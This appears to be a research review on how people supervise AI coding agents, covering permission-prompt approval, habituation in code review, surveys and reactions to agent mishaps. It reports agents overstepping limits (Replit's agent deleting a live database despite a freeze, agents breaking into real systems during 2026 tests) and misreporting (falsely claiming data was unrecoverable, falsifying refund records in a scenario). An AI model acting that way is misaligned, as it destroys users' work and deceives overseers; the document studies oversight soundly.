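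Anthropic published these results to justify a product change. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, in which the automated reviewer replaces most prompts. Poor performance by people strengthened the case for the change. This doesn't make the counts wrong, but the company chose which comparison to run and how to describe it. Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests for confirmation don't lead to safe behaviour and considers auto mode the better option, but he asks for more independent confirmation of the company's claims about prompt injection.

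One independent experiment found people much more alert. Yan had participants supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Those who had to decide on every action approved 96 of the 238 requests that involved overreach (40.3%). Seven of the 18 actions were overreach, so anyone reading the prompts would find a bad request every few minutes. Anthropic's testers had one bad request among what could be dozens of good ones, which is closer to ordinary use. The two studies differed in many other ways, but the contrast suggests that people refuse more readily when bad requests are common.

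Future usage records will be harder to interpret. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions, so a user who sees few permission prompts may never have chosen to see fewer.

### Do people still examine the finished work?

If experienced users had only moved their checking to a later stage, they should be examining finished work at least as closely as before. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examines this kind of checking on GitHub, where an agent can submit a pull request, a proposed change that somebody reviews before it becomes part of a project. The study covers 11,429 reviews by 400 people, each of whom reviewed at least 10 pull requests from agents over about seven months of 2025.

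In the earliest tenth of each person's reviews, 27.9% were approvals, 11.2% were requests for changes, and most of the rest were only comments. By the last tenth, approvals had risen to 42.4% and requests for changes had fallen to 5.6%. Comments on specific lines also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

Not everybody followed this pattern. Yu and colleagues compared the first half of each person's reviews with the second half and found that 52% of people became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

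The trend was more closely related to how many reviews a person had done than to the date. General leniency doesn't explain it, because approval of human-written pull requests fell in the same projects. Length doesn't explain it either, because the agents' pull requests didn't get shorter.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers may have learned from good results that agents deserve more trust, had too much to review, or fallen into the habit of approving. They favour habit combined with a growing workload, mainly because reviewers who came to approve more also tended to comment less. This is weaker evidence for habit than it seems, because a reviewer who finds less to criticise will also approve more and write less.

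The researchers had no measure of how good the agents' code was, and all four main agents were updated during the period. If the code improved, approving more of it was the right response. The figures therefore show that people object to finished work less often as they gain experience, but not that they miss more errors. The data also come from 2025, when agents were much weaker than in late 2026.

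The median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. This probably reflects how long pull requests waited in a queue, since reviewers don't spend half a day reading one.

### What developers say about themselves

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 developers who used agents at work and surveyed 115 others. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. In response to another question, 31.8% said they watched an agent less closely after it had performed reliably several times.

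Three interviewees relaxed their checking for different reasons, and only the first account resembles habituation. The first interviewee had been quite concerned about permissions initially, but found the requests were all alike and said, "after that, I stopped caring". The second complained that having to click something every 10 seconds defeated the purpose of a faster tool. The third described skipping review altogether with three hours left to deliver.

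Most respondents thought of themselves as careful. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions, and 47.7% said they read the requests carefully. Many also seemed to adjust their scrutiny to the risk, as 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write or delete files or to gain greater privileges.

Anthropic's testers behaved very differently when a clearly dangerous request appeared, although they were different people in an artificial setting. Developers may sincerely intend to slow down for dangerous commands but fail to notice when one appears. Students in the app-store experiment similarly stayed worried about forbidden permissions but rejected them less often. For this reason, Salerno and colleagues suspect that more than a third of developers have become less careful.

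On the other hand, they recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions. They also asked people to recall how they had changed, which is hard to do accurately. The survey is better evidence of why developers relax than of how many do.

### Experience includes mishaps

In these studies, users change how they supervise agents over months by turning on auto-approve, writing standing rules and approving more finished work. Much of this could be sensible. Within a single session, however, repeated prompts may make people less likely to refuse even a clearly dangerous command. That is hard to defend as calibration, because the command is just as dangerous at the fiftieth prompt as at the first.

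None of the studies separates the effect of mishaps from the rest of a user's experience, though experienced users must have had many. The sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected contain about 13 user messages each. In the coding logs of Tang and colleagues, people using agents from the command line objected about five times per 100 messages. At those rates, someone with 750 sessions would have objected

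750 × 13 × 0.05 ≈ 490 times.

This rough figure combines two groups of users, but even a quarter of it would be a long history of small mishaps. People with such a history use auto-approve about twice as often as beginners, so small mishaps are not enough, on average, to keep people approving each step.

Mishaps could still have slowed the change. The same users had also seen thousands of harmless actions, grown tired of prompts and learned where the settings were, and any of these could have outweighed the caution that mishaps taught them. Users who quit because of a mishap never reached 750 sessions. To isolate the effect of mishaps, researchers would have to measure how people's supervision of an agent changes right after one, and compare that with the supervision of equally experienced users whose agents had made no mistake.

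## What do users do after an agent's mistake has affected them?

Users who have experienced a type of agent failure tend to call it less serious than users who have only imagined it do, and to say they are more willing to delegate again. Many also write stricter instructions or check more of the agent's work. It is much less certain that they get better at catching the next mistake. The most direct evidence comes from three 2026 studies: a survey of frequent users, an experiment with programmers, and a trial in which students used an agent for everyday tasks.

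### Experienced and imagined failures

In 187 of the 365 ratings in the survey by Mittal and colleagues, participants had experienced the type of failure they rated. In 114, they had not but could imagine it happening in their work, and in 64 they did not think it would happen. The table shows how ratings from participants who had not experienced the failure differed from ratings from those who had, on scales from 1 to 5.

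| Rating | Thought the failure plausible | Thought the failure implausible |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.60 higher | 0.84 higher |
| Ease of noticing | 0.48 lower | 0.34 lower (possibly chance) |
| Willingness to delegate similar tasks again | 0.87 lower | 0.98 lower |

These estimates adjust for how harshly each person rates overall and how bad each type of failure is, so the gap did not arise just because people had mostly experienced the milder types.

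Mittal and colleagues liken the pattern to the description-experience gap, but nobody rated a failure both before and after experiencing it, so the survey can't show that anyone's view changed. Users may have become habituated to failures, or they may have learned, correctly, that they can recover from them. The failures people experienced may have been milder than the ones others imagined. Or the people who suffered most may have given up on agents, so the survey never reached them.

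### Did both groups rate the same thing?

Participants who had experienced a type of failure described the most recent occasion and rated how serious it was. The others read a scenario and rated how serious such a failure would be if it happened to them. The two groups therefore rated different events, even for the same type of failure.

Some of the scenarios were drastic. Besides the agent that wiped a live database, another handled refunds for a company and lost access to the payment system when the company changed its access keys. It then edited the refund records directly, so they showed refunds that no customer had received. Someone who had really seen an agent fail to adapt to a change might remember a milder failure, such as the agent retrying a broken connection for ten minutes.

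Severe cases, where the damage was hard to reverse, were rare in the coding logs of Tang and colleagues. In these cases, agents did things like finalising a software release without confirmation or deleting work the developer had not yet committed to the project's history. Most people who have experienced a failure will be remembering a much less serious one.

Not every scenario was drastic, though. In the one about an agent publishing code to a hobby project, the result was explicitly not catastrophic. Milder real cases probably explain a good part of the gap in severity, but we can't tell how much from the published figures. Researchers could find out by having everyone rate the same scenario, whatever their experience. They could also ask outsiders to grade participants' written accounts of real failures alongside the scenarios, without telling them which were real.

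### The people who quit

Mittal and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users, who rated how often they used agents at 4.73 out of 5 on average. Anyone who gave up on agents after losing a database would not have qualified. The group that had lost a database will therefore contain too many people who found the failure tolerable, a bias that doesn't affect the group that had never lost one.

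A made-up example shows how much quitting this would take. Suppose 100 users experience some type of failure, and half would rate its severity 4 and half 2, for an average of 3. For quitting alone to produce a gap of 0.60, the average among those who stay must fall to 2.4. That happens if 37.5 of the 50 harsher raters leave:

(12.5 × 4 + 50 × 2) / 62.5 = 2.4.

Quitting is unlikely to explain the whole gap in severity, because more than a third of the people affected by each type of failure would have to quit. Participants had experienced about half of the failure types they judged, so if each type drove away that many people, hardly anyone would be left to survey. Quitting could explain more of the gap in willingness to delegate, because people who are unwilling to delegate are the ones who leave.

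People can also stop using an agent gradually. For *A Life of Its Own*, Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026) interviewed ten women who had built AI companions, which are agents set up as partners or friends with their own memory and tools. One woman's agent kept choosing the wrong tools. She changed her prompts and gave it fewer tools, but the errors continued. Eventually she "no longer had that patience" and began talking more to a different company's model. Another woman put her companion aside for a time, partly because repairs had not restored the personality she knew.

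One woman changed models and another user stopped using the agent because small faults they had forgiven many times, rather than a single disaster, wore them out. This differs from growing careful or getting used to the faults. A survey of frequent users would probably still include the woman who changed models but might miss the user who stopped. The users in this group were unusual, and nine of them regarded the agent as a romantic partner, so they may have tried harder than most people would to keep it working.

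### Habituation or sensible learning?

If habituation explained the gap, people who had experienced a failure many times should rate it less serious than people who had experienced it once. Participants reported whether they had experienced each type of failure "once or twice", "several times" or "many times", but the comparison combines all three answers.

People with experience also rated failures as easier to notice, which would be unexpected if their attention had faded. This is only weak evidence against habituation, because people can report only the failures they noticed, and they may still notice failures they have stopped minding.

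Users may be recalibrating sensibly, because someone who has recovered from a failure knows how long the repair takes. Mittal and colleagues suggest that a failure seems less severe to experienced users because they have practical remedies they have used before. These users have learned that *L*, the size of the loss in the formula for when a check is worthwhile, is smaller than they feared.

But a failure should also raise a user's estimate of *p*, the chance of another one. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) summarises earlier research in which people thought an AI system less reliable after seeing it fail, and relied less on systems they thought unreliable. Recalibration can therefore make someone more willing to delegate only if reassurance about recovery outweighs their lower estimate of the system's reliability.

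In Tang and colleagues' logs of coding sessions, when a session contained a problem that the user objected to, the next session in the same project also contained one 51.9% of the time, compared with 33.6% after a session without one. One problem doesn't necessarily cause the next, because some projects are harder and some users object more readily. Whatever the cause, a problem in one session is a useful warning for a user deciding how closely to watch the next.

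People may also keep delegating for reasons unrelated to how they judge the failure. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes a woman whose chatbot repeatedly told her that a presentation was nearly finished, then failed ten hours before her meeting. She had to make the presentation herself, but she said "it wasn't like I'm not going to use it anymore", because the chatbot had helped her with much more important things, including leaving a religious cult. Another interviewee said, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place."

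These interviews concern chatbots, but an agent user could reason the same way. A programmer may consider a deleted folder a serious failure and still give the agent another task because it saves them ten hours a week. Delegating again is therefore poor evidence that a user has stopped minding mistakes.

### What users say they changed

Mittal and colleagues also asked participants what they did after a failure, or would do if one happened. Among those who had experienced a failure, the most common long-term remedy was changing the agent's instructions (36% of the remedies they described). Other remedies depended on the type of failure. People whose agent had overstepped its authority tended to change its permissions, while people whose agent had misreported its work tended to check its output by hand.

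One participant discarded an agent's changes, redid the fix, and began reading every diff, but rated the failure only "slightly serious". Another stopped an agent that was making a far too elaborate change. From then on, this participant agreed on the scope with the agent before letting it code, and limited its time and number of attempts. They rated the failure "not at all serious" and were extremely likely to delegate again.

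Both people became more careful, although their ratings look like those of people who had stopped worrying. This is a good reason not to treat the gap in severity ratings as a loss of vigilance. Someone may rate a failure as minor because they now have a procedure for dealing with it.

People who had only imagined a failure more often proposed changing permissions, whereas those who had experienced one more often changed their instructions or checked by hand. Mittal and colleagues see the experienced users as more pragmatic. But an agent can ignore instructions, as it did twice in the payments case. Taking away the agent's access to other folders would have worked even if the agent misread the request. Experienced users may be choosing the easiest remedy, or their tools may not offer a suitable restriction.

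Some people restrict an agent after it harms them. One of the women Feng and colleagues interviewed found that her companion had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection, so she made its access read-only. The researchers note that users tended to enforce limits this way only after something had gone wrong.

Users can also take over the work themselves. Tang and colleagues found that developers did this in 5.5% of the episodes where the researchers could see how the problem ended, and in 13.3% of those where the agent had expanded the task on its own initiative. The researchers suggest that clicking "undo" is easier than explaining to the agent what to reverse. Undoing the agent's work repairs the damage but doesn't necessarily change anything about the next task.

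### A visible failure followed by a hidden one

Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, one of whom said that finding an invented citation "snapped me out of it". They then had 36 programmers complete six short tasks with a coding agent to test whether a failure makes people better at catching errors in later work.

Participants worked in two rounds of three tasks. Before handing in each program, they had to run automatic checks, which the researchers warned covered only basic functions. Each round contained one task of each kind:

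| The agent's code | Automatic checks | How a participant could find the error |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Pass | There was no error |
| Silent error | Pass | By reading the code or testing the right case |
| Visible error | Fail | From a comment that explained the problem |

In one task, for example, the agent had to write code that combined overlapping classes in the same room. In the version with a silent error, the code also combined back-to-back classes, which should have stayed separate. In the version with a visible error, the code returned nothing.

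The order of the three kinds varied between participants, so some encountered the visible error before the silent one and others after it. Participants caught 39% of silent errors that came before a visible failure and 40% of those that came after one. Overall, seeing the agent fail made no detectable difference to how often they caught silent errors.

Timing may have mattered, however. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came on the task right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 (9%) when they had completed one correct task in between. These add up to 13 of 35 (37%), so the overall figure of 40% appears to count one task differently. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that a visible failure briefly renews people's attention and that a single success can undo this, but they call the evidence only suggestive.

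Even that may overstate the evidence. The 11 tasks came from only six people, and two more catches would have raised the rate from 9% to 27%. The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty, with participants catching the silent error 8% of the time in the class timetable and 75% of the time in the billing task. The difference between 50% and 9% remained after the researchers adjusted for this, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both sequences. A silent error that followed a correct task also always came last in its round, when participants may have been tired or keen to finish.

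Renewed attention wearing off also can't fully explain a rate as low as 9%. If that were the only cause, people should have gone back to catching about 39% of silent errors, as they did before a visible failure. Something else must have lowered the rate further, such as chance, the choice of tasks or where those tasks came in the round.

The benefit on the next task is uncertain too. For an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 39% and 50%, at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about

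(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.39 × 0.61 + 0.50 × 0.50) / (0.50 − 0.39)² ≈ 316

independent tasks in each group. This experiment had 24 that immediately followed a visible failure.

Even the "before" and "after" groups aren't fully separate. Every participant saw a visible failure in the first round, so they had all seen one by the time the second round began. If the researchers sorted tasks by their order within each round, as the group sizes suggest, then half of the silent errors in the "before" group came after an earlier visible failure.

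A lasting benefit would have been more likely if the visible failure had resembled the kind of error that passes the checks. In the spacecraft experiment, people who had seen an automated aid give a wrong diagnosis kept checking later diagnoses for two hours. In this study, the visible failure came with an explanation, so participants got little practice in finding errors themselves. They may have learned that the agent sometimes writes broken code and that the checks will catch it, which would not prepare them for an error that the checks miss.

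### After participants saw their results

Between the two rounds, the researchers showed participants how their first three programs had performed, and most participants learned that they had missed an error. In the second round, participants caught 51% of silent errors, up from 28% in the first.

| What participants did about the silent error | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required automatic checks | 92% | 91% |
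| Checked something relevant to the task's requirements | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 42% | 57% |
| Recognised the error | 31% | 54% |
| Fixed it | 28% | 51% |

Participants were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but they targeted their checks better and understood the results better. After adjustment for differences between tasks, only the improvements in recognising and fixing errors were statistically significant. Usage records that only counted checks would not have shown the improvement.

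When participants in an experiment learn from a mistake they discover, they may be learning about the experiment as well as the agent's code. One participant, who had expected to pass all three tasks and failed one, said this "made me think there might be a trap in the questions". Outside a laboratory, nobody plants an error in one task out of every three, so a user who finds one mistake has less reason to expect another soon.

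Practice could also explain the improvement. By the second round, participants knew the interface, had written several tests and had seen what sort of requirement the agent tended to break, so they might have improved without seeing any results. The experiment can't separate the two causes because no group completed the second round without feedback.

In the published counts, 26 people missed the first silent error. Of the 25 who completed the task with the second error in the same session, 12 (48%) caught it and 13 missed it, even after seeing their results. Of the ten people who had caught the first error, six (60%) caught the second.

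Participants' confidence on tasks with a silent error hardly changed, averaging 4.17 out of 5 in the first round and 4.09 in the second. In 34 of the 43 cases where participants missed the error and rated their confidence, they gave a 4 or 5. One reason may be that the automatic checks had passed, which several participants took as proof that the program worked.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked was more informative than asking how confident they felt. The sixteen participants who caught one silent error and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task where they caught the error. The rating was unreliable for comparing different people, because some called themselves thorough regardless of what they did. A survey after an agent mishap would therefore do better to ask users whether they have started checking more, rather than whether they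 feel confident.

### Regret over an email

A user may object to what an agent did even if the result was good. Pochampally and colleagues studied this reaction, called delegation regret, in 20 computer science undergraduates who had never used the agent OpenClaw. Each student completed five tasks with it in the same order, then rated each one from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust in the agent | Wanted it to ask before acting |
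|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students raised this as a concern. Many still thought the email itself was adequate. One said the agent "did a good job with the information provided" but considered it risky to let the agent send it without a second look.

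The students had asked the agent to send the email, so it had arguably stayed within its instructions. One student acknowledged this but still wanted "a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". On this view, a request to send an email authorises the agent only to prepare it, and the user keeps the right to approve sending it. Users can therefore feel that an agent has overreached even when it did what they literally asked, which makes it hard to define which actions are authorised.

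The size of the stakes doesn't explain the reaction. The researchers considered the submission check the most consequential task, but students were content to let the agent go ahead because it only told them which file to submit. The email went to another person and couldn't be unsent, and the study can't show which of these mattered more. The email also had the lowest success rating, so some of the discomfort may have come from dissatisfaction with what it said.

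Users also expressed regret when the agent did something harmless. Eight students remarked that it had saved a file without telling them while planning the schedule. Such a file is easy to delete, so they were objecting to the agent acting without telling them rather than to any damage.

Every student did the tasks in the same order, so the researchers can't fully separate the effect of a task from that of its position. But the fixed order also lets them see what happened after the unwelcome email. Students didn't become warier of everything the agent did. On the next three tasks, their trust returned to about its earlier level, and they wanted the agent to ask slightly less often than on the first task.

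This fits the evidence from automation experiments that people learn mainly about the kind of failure they saw. It could also mean that the discomfort passed quickly. A second email task would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but the students had only one. The study also recorded only what the students wanted, so it's unclear whether they would read a preview if they got one. Users of Claude Code approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so people who want more prompts may not answer them carefully.

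Afterwards, no student ruled out using such an agent. Nine would limit it to low-risk personal tasks, and seven would use it for many everyday tasks. The students knew the email had gone to a test account, and they might have felt stronger regret if it had gone to a real professor. Pochampally and colleagues leave open whether such regret fades with experience.

### What a longer study would need to measure

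A decisive study would follow new users from their first day with an agent for several months, including those who stop using it. It would record how often they read diffs, how often they refuse the agent's permission requests, and what they let it do without asking. To measure how well users catch errors, researchers could plant a few harmless ones, some similar to mishaps the user has already experienced and some different.

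Users would rate a fixed set of scenarios before anything went wrong, and again later. Outsiders would grade how serious each real mishap was. Each explanation for the gap in the survey would then predict a different result.

| Explanation | What researchers would expect to find |
|---|---|
| Habituation | Users react less to each further mishap of the same size, and miss more planted errors even where a mistake could be costly |
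| Sensible recalibration | Users check less where recovery proved easy, but as much as before where it would be hard |
| Milder real cases | Users rate the scenarios as severely after a mishap as they did before |
| Missing quitters | Individuals' ratings stay the same, but the average falls as the most worried users leave |

To test whether mishaps change how much users check an agent's work, researchers could randomly give some users a small, repairable mishap in a test project and let others complete the same work without one. If checking fell equally in both groups over three months, the mishap would not be the reason.

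The timing of the measurements matters as much as the number of users. Dissanayake and colleagues looked for an effect one or two tasks after a failure, while Mittal and colleagues asked about failures that could have happened at any time. Testing users on the next task, the next day and a month later would show whether their caution lasts. Researchers would also have to record every change to the model or its default settings during that month.

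## Do agent mishaps that happen to other people make users more careful?

So far there is no good evidence that hearing about other people's agent mishaps makes users more careful. In the most direct study, developers who knew of incidents involving agents were more likely to approve an agent's actions without close review than those who knew of none. If such stories did teach caution, users could learn from them about rare disasters, such as losing a live database, that few will ever experience themselves.

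### Developers who know about incidents

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 about how often they approved seven types of agent action without close review. Respondents were most careful about letting an agent read passwords and other sensitive files (21% often approved this without close review) and least careful about letting it use the internet or connected tools (36%). Overall, 64% often approved at least one of the seven types without close review.

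Nearly three quarters of respondents knew of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, such as an agent writing a password directly into code.

| | Often approved some type of action without close review | Did not | Share who did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aware of an incident or worrying practice | 103 | 44 | 70% |
| Not aware of any | 20 | 26 | 43% |

The odds ratio compares the odds in the two rows:

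(103 / 44) / (20 / 26) ≈ 3.0.

The 95% confidence interval is 1.46 to 6.38, so the association is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be fairly weak or very strong.

### Why awareness and laxity might go together

Wu and colleagues caution that heavy use of agents might explain the link, because heavy users may both hear about more incidents and approve more of their agents' actions without close review. A made-up example shows that this could produce the whole gap. Suppose 122 of the developers in the table are heavy users, of whom 94% know of an incident and 80% often approve actions without close review. Among the 71 light users, the figures are 46% and 35%. Even if knowing about incidents has no effect, about 70% of the informed developers and 43% of the others will often approve actions without close review.

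The example works only if heavy use is very closely tied to both awareness and lax approval. When the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited, the odds ratio fell only to 2.76, so the measured differences in use explain little of the gap. But the researchers did not count permission prompts, so two people who have used an agent every day for a year look the same in this analysis, even if one answers ten prompts a day and the other 300.

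Knowledgeable developers may also be better at recognising harmless commands, so it may be sensible for them to approve some quickly. Or they may check at a different stage, since 57% of all respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed. The awareness question was not limited to other people's mishaps, so some respondents may have been thinking of incidents in their own projects, and lax approval could have caused those incidents.

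Each person answered the survey only once, so it can't show whether hearing about an incident made anyone more or less careful. A developer who used to approve everything but began checking some commands after reading about a deleted database would still look less careful than a beginner who reads every prompt. The result is evidence against the idea that informed users are generally careful, but it doesn't show that hearing about incidents makes people careless.

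Worry did not reliably lead to caution either. Most respondents were very or extremely concerned about leaked data, excessive permissions and unsafe commands. Developers who were more concerned were more likely to take some privacy measures, such as removing sensitive details from a request, but none of 80 comparisons showed a significant link between concern and the use of safeguards. The 65 developers who worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven types of action without close review more often than other developers did.

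This is surprising given the earlier evidence that people exaggerate dangers they have only read about. The reason may be that these developers had also used agents themselves, for a median of 12 months. Someone who has watched an agent run thousands of commands safely may give that experience more weight than a report of one deleted database.

### What happened after Replit's agent deleted a database

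The best-known agent mishap of 2025 happened to Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software businesses. That July he was building an app with an agent made by Replit. According to SaaStr, after nine days of work the agent deleted a live database with records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters.

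The agent could reach the live data because the app used a single database for both testing and real use. It ran destructive commands after some of its queries came back empty. Then it wrongly reported that it had destroyed every version of the database and that nobody could restore it.

That false report could have made a recoverable loss permanent. According to Vanlightly, Lemkin tried a rollback despite the agent's advice and got the data back. The Stack notes that Replit's introductory documentation already described the rollback feature, which also covered database changes. A user who knew the product better would have had less reason to believe the agent.

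SFist (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that his staff had worked over the weekend on separating test databases from live ones. SaaStr lists other changes, including a simpler way to restore an app, a planning-only mode for the agent, and agent access to Replit's documentation. SaaStr welcomed these changes but doubted that they would enforce a freeze.

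Lemkin's reaction changed quickly. On 18 July he asked how anyone could use such a tool for a live product, and Tom's Hardware reported that he would not trust Replit with further projects. Two days later he responded to the planned fixes with "Mega improvements - love it!" In later posts on SaaStr's site, he calls himself "a mass convert" and says he has built more than 12 live applications with agents such as Replit's.

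This counts as a forgiven mishap, since he recovered the data and kept using agents. It is harder to say whether he also became less careful, because the posts don't show how closely he checks the agent's work. The later applications were in live use by the public, although SaaStr had advised businesses in its account of the deletion to keep such tools to prototypes and non-critical applications for the time being. But a live application need not be critical to a business, and Replit had removed the shared database that made the deletion possible.

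Replit's fix mattered more to its other customers than news of the incident did, because even those who had never heard of Lemkin got a separate test database. Publicity can therefore make agents safer to use by pressuring the vendor, even if no user becomes more careful.

Such a fix protects only the vendor's own customers. A few days later, Vanlightly read about Anurag Gupta, who lost files when Google's command-line agent, Gemini CLI, deleted them while he was trying it out. Replit's new databases would not have helped Gupta. Users learn more from Lemkin's story by asking what their own agent could delete than by concluding that Replit had a flaw.

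A single story is also poor evidence of how often agents destroy data. Suppose a million people each let an agent take 1,000 actions. If one action in 20,000 caused a serious loss, there would be 50,000 losses. At one in 100 million, there would be about ten. The public might hear of one or two in either case. The details of Lemkin's case are more useful than the fact that it happened, because anyone can check whether their agent has the same kind of access to live data.

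### Did the publicity put people off?

Replit seems to have gained users after the deletion. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, asked about agents in its annual survey from 29 May to 23 June 2025, shortly before Lemkin lost his data, and again in a smaller survey in late April 2026. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* reports that use of Replit grew by 22 percentage points between the two surveys. More respondents wanted to use Replit in the following six months than any other tool of its kind.

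The two surveys reached different people, and many respondents in 2026 may never have heard of the deletion. Others may have known about it but decided that Replit had fixed the problem. The growth suggests only that the bad publicity did not outweigh the product's appeal.

Use of agents in general grew too, as the same two surveys show.

| | Annual survey, 2025 | Smaller survey, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
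| Uses AI agents at work | 31% | 59% |
| Uses them daily | 14% | 37% |
| Strongly agrees that accuracy is a concern | 57% | 47% |
| Strongly agrees that security is a concern | 56% | 44% |
| Uses neither agents nor other AI tools | 14% | 21% |

Strong concern fell but remained common. The people in the last row were still not won over, although the survey doesn't distinguish those who had given up on AI after a mishap from those who had never used it. The annual survey had about 49,000 respondents and the later one 1,100, so small differences between their results may mean little.

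### Has trust risen with use?

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, 46% of developers distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it (ADTmag, 2026). Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) reports that the share with some level of trust rose from 31% in 2025 to more than 87%. New answer options could account for most of that apparent jump.

| Answer in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
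| Trust it for many tasks, but not important decisions | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk tasks only | 16.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important decisions | 6.6% |
| Do not trust it for most tasks | 12.3% |

The first four answers add up to 87%, but that includes people who trust AI only with low-risk tasks. They might well have chosen "distrust" in 2025, when the question was about accuracy in general. The 2026 answers are more informative on their own. Nearly half of respondents said their trust depended on being able to check, and only one in 15 would rely on AI for important decisions.

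Other comparisons between the two years have similar problems. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) notes that Stack Overflow also reworded its question about AI use in 2026 and changed how it identified professional developers. Stack Overflow recruits its volunteer respondents mainly through its own website, blog and email list. Most of them work with software, so they may be better able to check an agent's work than someone who uses one to book travel.

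### Why rising use with low trust doesn't settle the matter

Suppose two developers distrust their agents, and both use them for twice as much work as they did a year ago. One reads every diff because of that distrust. The other has stopped reading them but still says that agents are unreliable. Both would give the same answers to questions about use and trust, although only the first has stayed vigilant.

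People may use a tool they distrust if it saves enough time or their employer expects it. Their distrust may even make heavier use safe if it leads them to check the tool's work. They may also keep calling agents unreliable long after they stop acting on that belief, like the students in the app-store experiment who remained worried about forbidden permissions while approving more of them.

The population of users is changing as well. If everyone who used agents in 2025 still did in April 2026, then

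(59 − 31) / 59 ≈ 47%

of the users in 2026 were new. Average attitudes could therefore shift a great deal even if no individual's did. In the 2025 data, 49% of people who used AI daily trusted it, compared with 30% of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow (2026). Regular use may build trust, or people who trust AI may choose to use it more.

Questions about behaviour are more useful than questions about trust, but the answers depend on the wording. In Stack Overflow's survey of April 2026, 36% of respondents said they never let agents complete tasks without intervening and reviewed all output before the agent changed anything. Another 24% said they rarely let agents complete tasks without intervening. These respondents sound more careful than the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, most of whom often approved some type of action without close review. The samples differ, but people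 may also describe themselves as stricter when asked about their general practice than when given a list of particular actions.

Some evidence suggests that developers limit where they use AI. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% of those who develop with AI use it to write code in areas they know, while only 20% use it to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Such restraint would be a sensible response to Lemkin's experience, but without a figure from before the deletion, nobody can tell whether stories like his contributed to it. Developers may find AI less useful for that work, or their employers may forbid it.

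### The break-ins of summer 2026

Much more serious incidents followed a year later. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking abilities broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models had broken into real systems during tests.

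The institutions involved did far more than they do after a minor mishap. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training, Axios reported. In November, California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. This fits the view in disaster research that organisations change course only after a serious failure. It is also at least a partial exception to Rehberger's worry that AI companies grow steadily more relaxed.

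Nobody investigates a minor mishap, so what anyone learns from it depends largely on the user. The break-ins, however, gave ordinary users little to act on. They happened in tests that AI companies were running, and someone whose agent edits spreadsheets could reasonably think the companies should solve the problem. Users who concluded more broadly that agents may go beyond the limits people set would still have to work out which of their own agent's permissions to change.

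### Did ordinary users change their habits?

None of these surveys covered the same users before and after a publicised mishap. Wu and colleagues questioned developers within weeks of the break-ins and found that lax approval was common, but they had no earlier survey for comparison, so the developers might have been even laxer in June.

Anthropic's usage figures show no obvious sign that users became more careful. The share of permission prompts that Claude Code users approved was slightly higher in the company's August report than in its March one. However, a few days of extra care after the news broke could easily go undetected in two averages five months apart, and users may have been seeing a different mix of requests by August.

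Later figures will be even harder to interpret, because Anthropic made auto mode the default on most plans on 14 August, in the middle of the disclosures. To isolate the effect of the news, researchers would need to compare how often users refused risky requests in the weeks before and after it, including only users whose settings and agent stayed the same.

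## What helps people learn caution from small mishaps?

Changing the tools might make users more careful if news of other people's mishaps doesn't reliably do so. Some changes show users what they missed, and others limit the damage a mishap can do. These aims can conflict, because a tool that repairs every mistake without telling the user protects their files but gives them no reason to check more carefully next time. The evidence that such changes reduce harm is stronger than the evidence that they make users more vigilant.

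### Showing people what they missed

Feedback has the most direct support. In the experiment with planted errors, programmers caught many more silent errors after seeing how their first programs had performed, although practice may explain part of the gain.

This is harder to arrange in ordinary work, where nobody knows where the errors are. When a fault appears in live software, a team could trace it to the agent's change and show the reviewer the line they accepted. A vendor could also plant harmless test requests among real ones. Airport security systems similarly add a fake weapon to the X-ray image of a bag from time to time, then tell the screener whether they caught it. In the spacecraft experiment, a single early failure kept people checking for two hours, but nobody has tried planted failures on agent users over months.

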